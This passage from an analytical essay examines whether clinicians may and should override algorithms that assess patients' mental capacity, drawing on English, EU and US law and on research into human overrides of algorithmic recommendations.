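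Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out when someone may treat or care for a patient who cannot consent. Before acting, he must take reasonable steps to establish whether the patient lacks capacity "in relation to the matter in question". When he acts, he must reasonably believe that she lacks capacity and that the act will be in her best interests. If he meets these conditions, his legal position is the same as if she had been able to consent and had consented.

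According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, section 5 protects people from claims such as battery and from prosecution for assault, and a range of people may act under it in a single day. The section does not appoint one assessor whose finding covers everyone. A doctor who inserts a feeding tube needs a reasonable belief that the patient lacks capacity, and so does the nurse who later gives drugs through it, though the nurse can presumably base that belief on the doctor's notes.

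In version 1, the clinician believes that Ms B has capacity. She cannot use section 5 to justify continuing the ventilation, because it requires her to believe that Ms B lacks capacity. The algorithm's output makes no difference unless it changes her mind. If she defers to it while still believing that Ms B can decide, she is probably committing the same trespass that Ms B's hospital committed after 8 August 2001. If she is unsure, Butler-Sloss's guidance allows her to care for Ms B in the patient's best interests while she resolves the doubt.

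In version 2, the algorithm's output is that Ms B has capacity, but the clinician believes she lacks it. Section 5 allows the clinician to continue ventilation if that belief is reasonable and the clinician took reasonable steps to reach it. The output is evidence against that belief, and if the algorithm had a good record, a court would probably want to know why the clinician rejected it.

It is harder to say whether a clinician could rely on an algorithm's output alone, but there are some arguments for allowing it. According to the Legal Action Group, reasonable steps do not necessarily include a capacity assessment. People who act under section 5 often depend on what others tell them, and a good algorithm might be more reliable than a hurried colleague. In the Boston test, clinicians had judged that 84% of the flagged patients lacked capacity, which is well above the 50% threshold for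 the balance of probabilities.

But the 84% comes from a test that left out all the uncertain patients, and it would presumably be lower in an ordinary emergency department. Neither the tool nor the Turkish models assessed whether patients could make a particular decision, which is what section 5 is about.

Section 1 of the Act also requires that a patient be given help with deciding, and a score calculated from her records cannot show that anyone gave it. Section 2 forbids concluding that she lacks capacity merely because she has a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about her. A model that relies heavily on diagnosis comes close to doing this.

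Which steps are reasonable also depends on what else the clinician could have done. If the patient is awake and he has ten minutes to talk to her, a court seems unlikely to excuse him for reading a score instead. If she is unconscious, he does not need the score to know that she lacks capacity.

So an output from any of the tools tested so far would probably not be enough by itself. But if software interviewed the patient about the decision in question, explained the treatment in words she could follow, and tried again when she was less tired, most of these objections would no longer apply. A clinician who relied on it might then be in much the same position as one who relies on a colleague's assessment. No hospital is known to make capacity findings this way, so courts have probably not ruled on this.

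### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

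This requirement concerns design and does not by itself give a doctor a right she can enforce against her employer. Article 26 is more useful to her because it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that appointed an overseer but forbade any departure from the output would struggle to show that the overseer had any authority. However, the hospital chooses the overseer, who could be a manager or a specialist in another building. The Act does not settle what happens if the overseer accepts an output and the bedside doctor rejects it.

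Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a capacity algorithm could become one in two ways.

One route to high-risk status is through product law, which covers an AI system that is a medical device needing outside certification, or a safety component of one. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such certification. But a developer might argue that a capacity algorithm has no medical purpose because it is meant to establish who should decide about treatment. The argument seems weak for software that also tests for an impairment of the mind or brain, and stronger for software that only checks whether a patient has understood a leaflet. General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap, because doctors can put the Turkish study's question to the models it tested, even though those models were not sold as medical devices.

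The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely to improve efficiency does not qualify. A capacity screen built into a larger device might fall outside the definition if its developer described it as a way to save psychiatrists' time, which is one of the benefits that MacIntyre and colleagues hoped for. (If the screen were a medical device in its own right, this would not matter.)

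A tool can also be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. Capacity assessment is not on the list, but software that helps courts establish facts is, so a tool like the one tested in Turkey could be high-risk if a court in the EU used it in guardianship cases. The list also includes software for triaging emergency patients, but a capacity screen does not determine who is treated first.

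None of these duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation does not define "substantial". A hospital could therefore buy a capacity algorithm in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

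The duties could also be narrowed before they take effect. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the Commission had separately proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. If that proposal is adopted, a clinician's power to override will depend on whether the device rules contain a provision like Article 14.

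### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A finding of incapacity would certainly qualify because it takes away a patient's power to refuse treatment.

The EU's Court of Justice has rejected an argument similar to one a hospital might make, that its decisions are never based solely on automated processing because a doctor signs every finding. The case, decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA said it had only produced a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held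 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person would lose the protection of Article 22, since the lender might be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

The same reasoning could apply if doctors quickly confirmed clear cases, as MacIntyre and colleagues suggested. If doctors confirmed nearly all of them after a glance at the chart, a court might well conclude that the software had made the findings. A hospital could defend itself by showing that its doctors examined the patients and sometimes disagreed with the output. A low rate of disagreement would not prove that the doctors had simply deferred to the algorithm, because it might be right about clear cases.

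SCHUFA and the lender, however, were separate companies, and the ruling was meant to prevent a gap in responsibility between them. A hospital that runs its own software has no other company to pass responsibility to. Its position is more like the lender's if it sends patients' records to an outside company and receives a score. It is unclear how far the ruling extends to clinicians, and it does not bind English courts, because the United Kingdom left the EU before the court ruled.

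Article 22's exceptions are narrow for health data. A fully automated decision based on such data requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Asking for consent is awkward when the patient's capacity is in doubt. She may still be able to consent to the use of software even if she lacks the capacity to refuse an operation, because these are different decisions. But somebody would have to assess her capacity to consent to the software before it could be used.

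The GDPR does not give clinicians a right to override the algorithm, but it gives hospitals a strong reason to let them, because a doctor's involvement does not make a decision human if the doctor is not allowed to disagree with the output.

### The Right to Override Act

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the Right to Override Act (S. 2997), which Senator Ed Markey introduced in October 2025. According to MeriTalk, he justified the bill at a Senate hearing by describing nurses who could not override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", and health workers whose employers had punished them for disagreeing with an algorithm. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common either problem is.

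The U.S. Senate bill would cover any algorithm that supports decisions by producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, which includes every kind of capacity algorithm. Employers that use such software would have to adopt a policy that prevents its outputs from replacing professionals' independent judgment. The policy would have to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if they judge this appropriate for the patient, or if the law requires it.

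Employers would also have to train staff in how the software works, how developers built it, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it. A committee would review the policy at least every quarter. Unions would have seats on the committee, and managers could not outnumber other staff.

An employer could not dismiss, demote, discipline or otherwise disadvantage a professional for an override that complied with these rules. The Department of Labor could fine the employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to ten times as much for repeated ones. The professional could also sue for damages, including $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation.

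The provisions on data are the most debatable. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing data about how often a particular professional follows or overrides the software. The same would apply to data about a group if someone could reasonably work out who was in it. The provisions make exceptions for explaining a decision to a patient and for legal proceedings, and the employer could still review how well the software performs.

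The ban would presumably stop managers from ranking staff by how obediently they follow the algorithm. It could also make it hard to learn whose overrides are usually right. A hospital may have only two or three psychiatrists who assess capacity, so almost any breakdown of their overrides would identify them. The bill does not define "sharing", and it is unclear whether a head of department could see the figures to help a colleague who was often wrong.

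For capacity assessments, the larger problem is that the bill's test for overriding is based on what is appropriate for the patient, which is the wrong question. A doctor might sincerely think it appropriate for Ms B to stay alive, and so override the algorithm's assessment that she has capacity. Butler-Sloss warned against this confusion between a patient's choice and her ability to choose. The bill does require the professional to act within her scope of practice, and the law on capacity would still apply to the finding itself. But an employer that copied the bill's wording into its policy would give staff poor guidance. A better policy would have the clinician judge whether the patient has the four abilities for this decision.

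The bill also omits several provisions for handling disagreements about capacity. It does not require a clinician to examine the patient before overriding the algorithm or to record her reasons. It provides no way to resolve a disagreement between a clinician who accepts the output and one who does not. Patients would have no right to know that an algorithm had assessed them or to ask a clinician to override it. The ban on retaliation would not protect a clinician who was punished for following an output. The bill would not shield anyone from a malpractice claim over an override.

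LegiScan's record of the bill, *Right to Override Act* (2025), showed no action as of late August 2026 beyond referral to a Senate committee on the day Markey introduced it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### State laws

California came close to enacting a right to override in September 2026. The legislature passed two bills on clinical AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on the same day.

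The law he signed takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function reserved by law for licensed professionals. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the Medical Board of California took a neutral position, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

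Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the law as "The Clinician Makes the Final Call". This slightly overstates the law's text, which protects the clinician's ability to exercise judgment but does not require her to use it. A doctor who accepted every output without thinking would not obviously put her hospital in breach, as long as she had been free to use her own judgment.

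A court would probably find that the law covers capacity algorithms, since its exceptions are mainly for administrative tasks such as booking appointments. This is uncertain because the law covers software that aids decisions about "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment", and a capacity algorithm affects treatment only indirectly, by helping to establish who decides. It is also uncertain whether the ban on independent AI applies, because that depends on whether the law reserves capacity findings for licensed professionals. California law probably does, since the state based its rules on the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model statute that has the patient's primary physician determine capacity.

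The vetoed bill addressed retaliation, which the law does not mention. Under the bill's final wording, given in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not have punished someone providing direct patient care solely for overriding or relying on the software's output. The employer could still have required staff to follow its ordinary procedures, but not any that obliged them to defer to the software. Holland & Knight report that Newsom objected to the "solely" test as impractical and thought the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards.

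The first objection has some force. An employer will rarely admit that it dismissed a doctor only because she overrode an algorithm, and can usually cite another reason. The Senate bill avoids the word "solely", but someone would still have to determine the employer's real reason. Until California legislates again, a hospital there could allow overrides and then give lower ratings to the staff who make them. A clinician might argue that she does not retain the ability to use her judgment if she can be denied a promotion for using it, but the new law does not settle that question.

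Other states have focused on psychotherapy. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes laws that took effect in Maine in July 2026 and in Colorado in August. Both forbid therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions and require a professional to review any treatment plan it generates. In Texas, behaviour analysts may not use AI as the sole basis for an assessment. Illinois is stricter. According to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), therapists there may not use AI to "detect emotions or mental states", even if they review the result.

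Most capacity assessments in hospitals are not psychotherapy, so these laws would seldom apply to them. But they offer an alternative to a right to override, which is to give an output no effect until a professional approves it. This rule seems safer for capacity findings, because a patient should not lose the right to decide just because a clinician was busy or did not notice the output, as could happen under a right to override. Requiring approval for every screening result could be a problem, though, because a clinician who has to approve hundreds of flags may stop reading them. Newsom vetoed a separate bill on psychotherapy partly because it would have required clinicians to approve routine screening determinations.

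### The position in each jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Reasonably settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Whoever treats a patient without consent under section 5 must reasonably believe that she lacks capacity, whatever the algorithm's output | Whether an output from a much better tool could be enough to make that belief reasonable |
| European Union | Patients have a right under the GDPR not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by software, with narrow exceptions for health data | Whether SCHUFA covers a clinician who nearly always accepts the output; whether capacity algorithms are medical devices, and so whether Article 14 will apply to them from August 2028 |
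| United States, federal law | Congress has not enacted a right to override | Whether it will pass S. 2997 or something similar |
| California | From January 2027, providers must be able to use independent judgment when software informs care | Whether the law covers capacity algorithms; whether an employer may penalise an override |
| Colorado and Maine | Therapists must review treatment plans that AI generates | What applies to capacity assessments outside therapy |

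## Whether overriding makes the finding more accurate

Clinicians are largely free in law to override a capacity algorithm, but patients may not benefit when they do. When MacIntyre and colleagues warned that giving doctors the last word could harm patients, their argument needed four premises:

1. The algorithm is right about capacity more often than doctors are.
2. A doctor who has the final say will sometimes override the algorithm when it is right.
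3. Doctors will introduce more errors by overriding the algorithm than they will correct.
4. Wrong findings harm patients.

If all four premises are true, patients would be better off if doctors could not override the algorithm. MacIntyre and colleagues claimed only that there is a risk of this, and they stated the first premise hypothetically. The second premise is almost certainly true, since nobody overrides perfectly. The fourth is also true, although a false finding of capacity and a false finding of incapacity may do very different amounts of harm. The first and third premises still need to be examined.

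No capacity algorithm has yet met the first premise, and without a gold standard it would be hard to show that one had. MacIntyre and colleagues had some grounds for thinking one eventually might. Even well-trained people find capacity hard to judge, so an algorithm would not have to be very good to do better. They also cite a study of patients recovering from surgery, in which software that read facial expressions gave exactly the right pain score in 53% of cases, and nurses in 14.9%. But researchers can ask a patient how much pain she is in, whereas asking her if she has capacity would not settle whether she does.

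The first premise is also about averages. An algorithm could be more accurate than doctors across a whole hospital and still be less accurate than doctors at assessing patients who speak through a valve on a ventilator, as Ms B did, if its developers had data on very few such patients.

### The comparison with a radiologist

MacIntyre and colleagues suggest that ignoring a robust algorithm may be like a primary physician ignoring a radiologist's reading of a scan, or a resident dismissing a supervising physician's direction. This is a good argument against ignoring the output, since a doctor who disregards a reliable opinion for no reason is probably making a mistake, wherever the opinion came from. But a doctor can consider the output carefully and still disagree with it.

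Comparing the algorithm to a radiologist works less well when the algorithm uses only the patient's records. A radiologist has usually seen better evidence than the physician, because she has studied the scan and the physician has no better way to see inside the patient. The best evidence about capacity is a conversation with the patient about the decision, and the clinician has had that conversation. Such an algorithm is more like a radiologist who has read the referral letter but not seen the scan. The comparison would fit much better if the software interviewed the patient itself.

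A physician who doubts a reading can also phone the radiologist and mention an old operation that could explain a shadow on the scan, and the radiologist may change the report. A resident can likewise tell the attending what the patient said that morning. With a language model, a doctor can type in a new fact and ask again. A risk score with a fixed list of inputs can't take into account a fact outside that list, so the doctor has to do that herself.

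### One hundred assessments

Even if the first premise is true, the third does not follow. Suppose that an algorithm is right about capacity in 90 of 100 cases, that a clinician is right in 80, and that their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in 72 cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both be wrong in 2 (0.1 × 0.2). They will disagree in the other 26. Because a patient either has capacity or lacks it, one of them is right each time they disagree. The algorithm is right in 18 of those cases and the clinician in 8.

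| What the clinician does when she disagrees | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct findings out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Always overrides | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Overrides in 6 cases, picked at random | About 2 | About 4 | About 88 |
| Overrides in 6 cases, picked well | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Overrides only when she is right | 8 | 0 | 98 |

The clinician is right 80% of the time in general, but only 31% of the time (8 of 26 cases) when the algorithm disagrees with her. Her general accuracy is therefore not enough to justify an override. She also needs some sign that this is one of the 8 cases in which she is right. She does not need to be certain, because an override improves accuracy on average as long as it is more likely to be right than wrong.

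So the third premise is true of a clinician who always trusts her own judgment but not of one who chooses her overrides well, even though both are less accurate than the algorithm when they work alone.

How much a clinician can improve accuracy by overriding the algorithm also depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 10 cases and the clinician in 20. If she is wrong in every case where the algorithm is wrong, they disagree in only 10 cases and she is wrong in all of them, so no override can help. If they are never wrong about the same patient, they disagree in 30 cases and she is right in 10, so overriding only in those 10 would make every finding correct. A clinician who relies on the same chart notes as the algorithm will probably share many of its mistakes, while one who has talked to the patient is more likely to make different ones.

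### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a usually accurate formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home, because the formula did not include the injury and the injury almost settles the question by itself.

The review *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital version. An algorithm recommends sending a patient home for physiotherapy, which makes sense given the medical record. But the patient cannot walk even on level ground, and the home has stairs at the building's entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom.

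Similar cases could arise with capacity. The algorithm may have used an interview done while the patient's hearing aid was missing, or a dementia diagnosis that belonged in somebody else's record. In version 2 of Ms B's case, where the algorithm's output is that she has capacity, she might tell the clinician that the ventilator is pumping poison into her, which she had told nobody before.

In each case the clinician has information that the algorithm lacked and that bears strongly on whether the patient can decide. By contrast, a clinician who overrides the algorithm because the patient has dementia, when the algorithm already had that diagnosis, is only giving the diagnosis more weight than the algorithm did. If the first premise is true, the algorithm is probably better at weighing it.

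People who want to override an algorithm can find a "broken leg", an unusual fact that seems to justify the override, in almost any case. In Ms B's case, the hospital trust's barrister offered several that an algorithm might well have missed, but none persuaded the judge. A clinician who is horrified by a patient's request may similarly treat a moment's hesitation as evidence that the patient lacks capacity.

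Still, I expect real broken-leg cases to be more common in capacity assessments than in most forecasts. A clinician can test a patient's abilities directly, whereas nobody can check in the afternoon whether a man will go to the cinema that evening. If the algorithm's output is that a patient cannot understand a proposed operation, and she then explains it correctly in her own words, the clinician has direct evidence against that output. Her explanation doesn't prove that she can appreciate or weigh the information, but the clinician can test those abilities too.

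### Overrides by judges, managers and screeners

Nobody seems to have measured whether overrides make capacity findings more accurate. The closest evidence is about people who override algorithms in other jobs, and much of it supports the third premise.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

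To evaluate these overrides fairly, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge releases more people and so will see more misconduct. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released. Some of those defendants had been detained, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They could do this using defendants whom more lenient judges had released, because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

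On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The roughly 10% who did better than the algorithm were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

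The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants whose records looked similar. The difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

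The 90% figure probably doesn't carry over to capacity assessments. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and involved no questions to the defendant, so they had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm didn't account for. They were also predicting future behaviour, whereas a capacity assessor judges a present ability. The variation between judges seems more likely to carry over. A psychiatrist who has just seen a patient die after refusing treatment might become quicker to find incapacity in the next patient, much as the weaker judges became quicker to detain.

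An interview does not guarantee good overrides either. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and recruiters could combine the rating with what they learned from interviews and CVs. The test increased how long new workers stayed in the job by about 25%.

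The researchers then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. To get each manager's exception rate, they divided the exceptions by the maximum number possible, because a manager with only green applicants cannot make any. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job 6% to 7% less time.

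These managers may have had worse green applicants to choose from. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same managers had passed over and hired later. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows, and that estimate was imprecise. The researchers also had data on output per hour for a smaller group of workers, and found no sign that those hired as exceptions made up for quitting sooner by working faster.

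Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. They also warn that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled work. The more important difference for capacity is that a recruiter uses an interview to guess how long someone will stay, which the applicant may not know herself, while a capacity interview lets the patient demonstrate the abilities in question.

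Some of the research on doctors is equally discouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, though they could also be overconfident.

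The most encouraging study is of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because a fault had given the tool incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the workers had been shown and the decisions they had made.

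The workers caught many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those flagged in error.

"Wrong" here means different from the score the algorithm would have given with correct data, and even that score could have been a poor guide to the child's risk. But there is some independent evidence that the workers were right. When social workers investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

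De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers still heard the calls and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the data behind the score was not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A clinician who interviews patients and has assessed capacity without software is in a similar position. But a clinician who has always used an algorithm may not learn to assess patients well enough to notice when it is wrong.

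The fault also produced errors that were unusually easy to catch, because the workers' screens showed relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The study provides less evidence that people can tell when an algorithm has all the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

### When clinicians fail to override

A clinician can also make findings less accurate by following the algorithm too readily. In the earlier example, the algorithm was wrong in 8 cases that the clinician would have got right. If seeing the output first leads her to abandon her correct judgment in half of those cases, she can fix only 4 of the errors.

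Her agreement would also be weaker evidence that a finding is correct. When she and the algorithm reach the same conclusion independently, they are right in 72 cases out of 74, or 97%. If she copies the output, they agree in all 100 cases and are right in 90. Her signature would then give the hospital no more reason to trust a finding than the algorithm's output alone.

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it, such as when a doctor doesn't assess a confused patient because a screening tool gave her a low score. They make a commission error when they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, such as when a doctor relies on the output to record a finding of incapacity although the patient has just explained her choice clearly.

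The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasting and automation bias in diagnosis. Capacity assessment is closer to diagnosis, so automation bias may be the greater danger. Complex tasks and time pressure, which are common on a busy ward, make automation bias worse.

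Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover trial in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall. But nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using it were associated with being misled by the AI, and experts were vulnerable as well as beginners. When interviewed, the clinicians denied that it had misled them, so hospitals can't find out how common automation bias is just by asking their staff. Janhonen and colleagues also describe a study in which doctors read electrocardiograms less accurately when an automated diagnosis was wrong.

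Despite these results, software can still help clinicians. Janhonen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both care and patients' outcomes. A tool can mislead clinicians whenever it is wrong and still help overall, if it is right often enough. But a person and an algorithm together don't reliably do better than the better of the two alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people given an algorithm's predictions often decide no better than people working alone, and that even when they improve, they can still do worse than the algorithm.

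Radiologists are relevant here because of the comparison that MacIntyre and colleagues made. According to Angelova and colleagues, a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also received information about the patient's background.

Most experiments of this kind probably underestimate what a clinician could add to a capacity assessment. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* used invented patients, and acknowledges that a real clinician would also notice visible distress, unusual responses and other signs that a written case cannot reproduce. If the clinician and the algorithm have exactly the same information, the clinician cannot correct the algorithm with a decisive fact that it lacks.

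Clinicians may also follow an algorithm's output for reasons other than believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright explains that a recommendation changes the repercussions a judge faces for a decision, presumably because the judge can point to it if things go wrong.

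Public scrutiny seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. A doctor who expects more trouble for overriding an algorithm than for following it might well behave the same way.

### Whether explanations help

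Clinicians might be better at deciding when to override an algorithm if they could see why it had produced an output. MacIntyre and colleagues were concerned that doctors using an opaque system would not notice when biased or incorrect information had affected the result, and so would not step in. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI to Support Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 British GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians about a tool for choosing treatments. One of the interviewees' main conditions for using it was that they could see the reasons for a recommendation, so that an experienced clinician could make the final decision.

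There is little evidence that explanations make clinicians more accurate. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding an image that highlighted what had influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

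Other studies in the review measured whether people understood and trusted the explanations. In one, 97 clinicians rated both highly. These ratings are not very reassuring, because an explanation does harm if it makes a clinician trust a wrong output.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* points out that an algorithm can rely on the same factors when it is right and when it is wrong, which is one reason explanations may not reveal errors. Suppose a clinician learns that an output of incapacity was mainly due to a diagnosis of dementia. The same diagnosis would also explain many correct outputs, so the explanation does little to help her tell whether this one is correct. Explanations from language models can also sound sensible when the conclusion is wrong, as most of them did in the Turkish guardianship study.

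An explanation might be more useful if it listed the facts the algorithm used. The hotline workers in Allegheny County saw only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had also displayed its data, but might equally have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. I think a list of facts is worth trying for a capacity algorithm. A clinician can't easily check how the software weighed a patient's answers, but the list would let her notice missing information, such as a sedative given the night before.

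### Testing this for capacity

Researchers could directly study whether overrides bring capacity findings closer to expert opinion or further from it. A clinician would interview a patient and record a finding, then see the algorithm's output and record a final finding. An expert panel would judge the patient's capacity from a recording of the interview, without knowing the clinician's findings or the algorithm's output. The researchers could then count how many overrides agreed with the panel, and how often clinicians abandoned a first finding that the panel shared.

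Such a study would need many patients. In the earlier example, a clinician who chose well made only six overrides in 100 assessments and was right in five of them. A clinician with an even chance of being right each time would do at least that well in six overrides about 11% of the time. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still found most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify reliably who was good at overriding. A single hospital would probably need years to learn this about its psychiatrists.

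## Why the direction of an override matters

When the decision is whether to switch off a ventilator, some wrong findings are worse than others, although the example of a hundred assessments in the last section weighted them equally. The direction of an override determines which kind of wrong finding the clinician risks.

### What each error costs

| | Version 1: the algorithm's output is incapacity, and the clinician finds capacity | Version 2: the algorithm's output is capacity, and the clinician finds incapacity |
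|---|---|---|
| She overrides and is wrong | The patient dies because of a choice she was unable to make | A capable patient stays on the ventilator against her will |
| She follows the algorithm and it is wrong | A capable patient stays on the ventilator against her will | The patient dies because of a choice she was unable to make |

The usual reason for fearing the death more is that a clinician can correct a false finding of incapacity the next day, but not a false finding of capacity after the patient has died.

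Unwanted treatment is only partly reversible, and its harm grows with time. Ms B spent about a year on the ventilator after she first asked doctors to switch it off, and switching it off later could not undo that year. She thought living on the ventilator was worse than dying, so anyone who calls her extra year the safe error is using the doctors' values instead of hers.

Either error can also do less harm than it seems to. If doctors wrongly find that a patient has capacity and stop a treatment she refuses, her surrogate may have stopped it too, because her family and her advance directive both confirm that she would have refused it anyway. A false finding of incapacity does less harm if the surrogate promptly carries out the patient's wishes, although the patient has still lost the right to decide for herself.

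Reassessing a patient soon after a finding of incapacity limits the harm if the finding was false, but assessments can also do harm. Mirza and Appel, in *Capacity Reconceptualized*, warn that a patient who found one assessment humiliating may agree to treatment she doesn't want in order to avoid another. Or she may refuse to take part, and the assessor will then probably conclude that she cannot express a choice.

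### A threshold for overriding

Let p be the chance that the clinician is right, given that she and the algorithm disagree. Let L(o) be the cost of wrongly overriding the algorithm and L(f) the cost of wrongly following it. If she overrides, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L(o). If she follows the algorithm, the expected cost is p × L(f). Overriding is therefore better when

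p > L(o) ÷ (L(o) + L(f)).

In the earlier example, the clinician was right in 8 of 26 disagreements, so p is about 31%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and she should follow the algorithm. If wrongly following is three times as bad as wrongly overriding, the threshold falls to 25% and she should override, even though she will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The two choices are equally good when wrongly following is 2.25 times as bad as wrongly overriding (18 ÷ 8).

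Suppose that a death the patient could not competently choose is three times as bad as unwanted treatment. In version 2, where the clinician doubts Ms B's capacity and the algorithm does not, the threshold is 25%. In version 1, where their positions are reversed, it is 75%. A clinician with a 31% chance of being right should override in version 2 but not in version 1, so Ms B stays on the ventilator in both.

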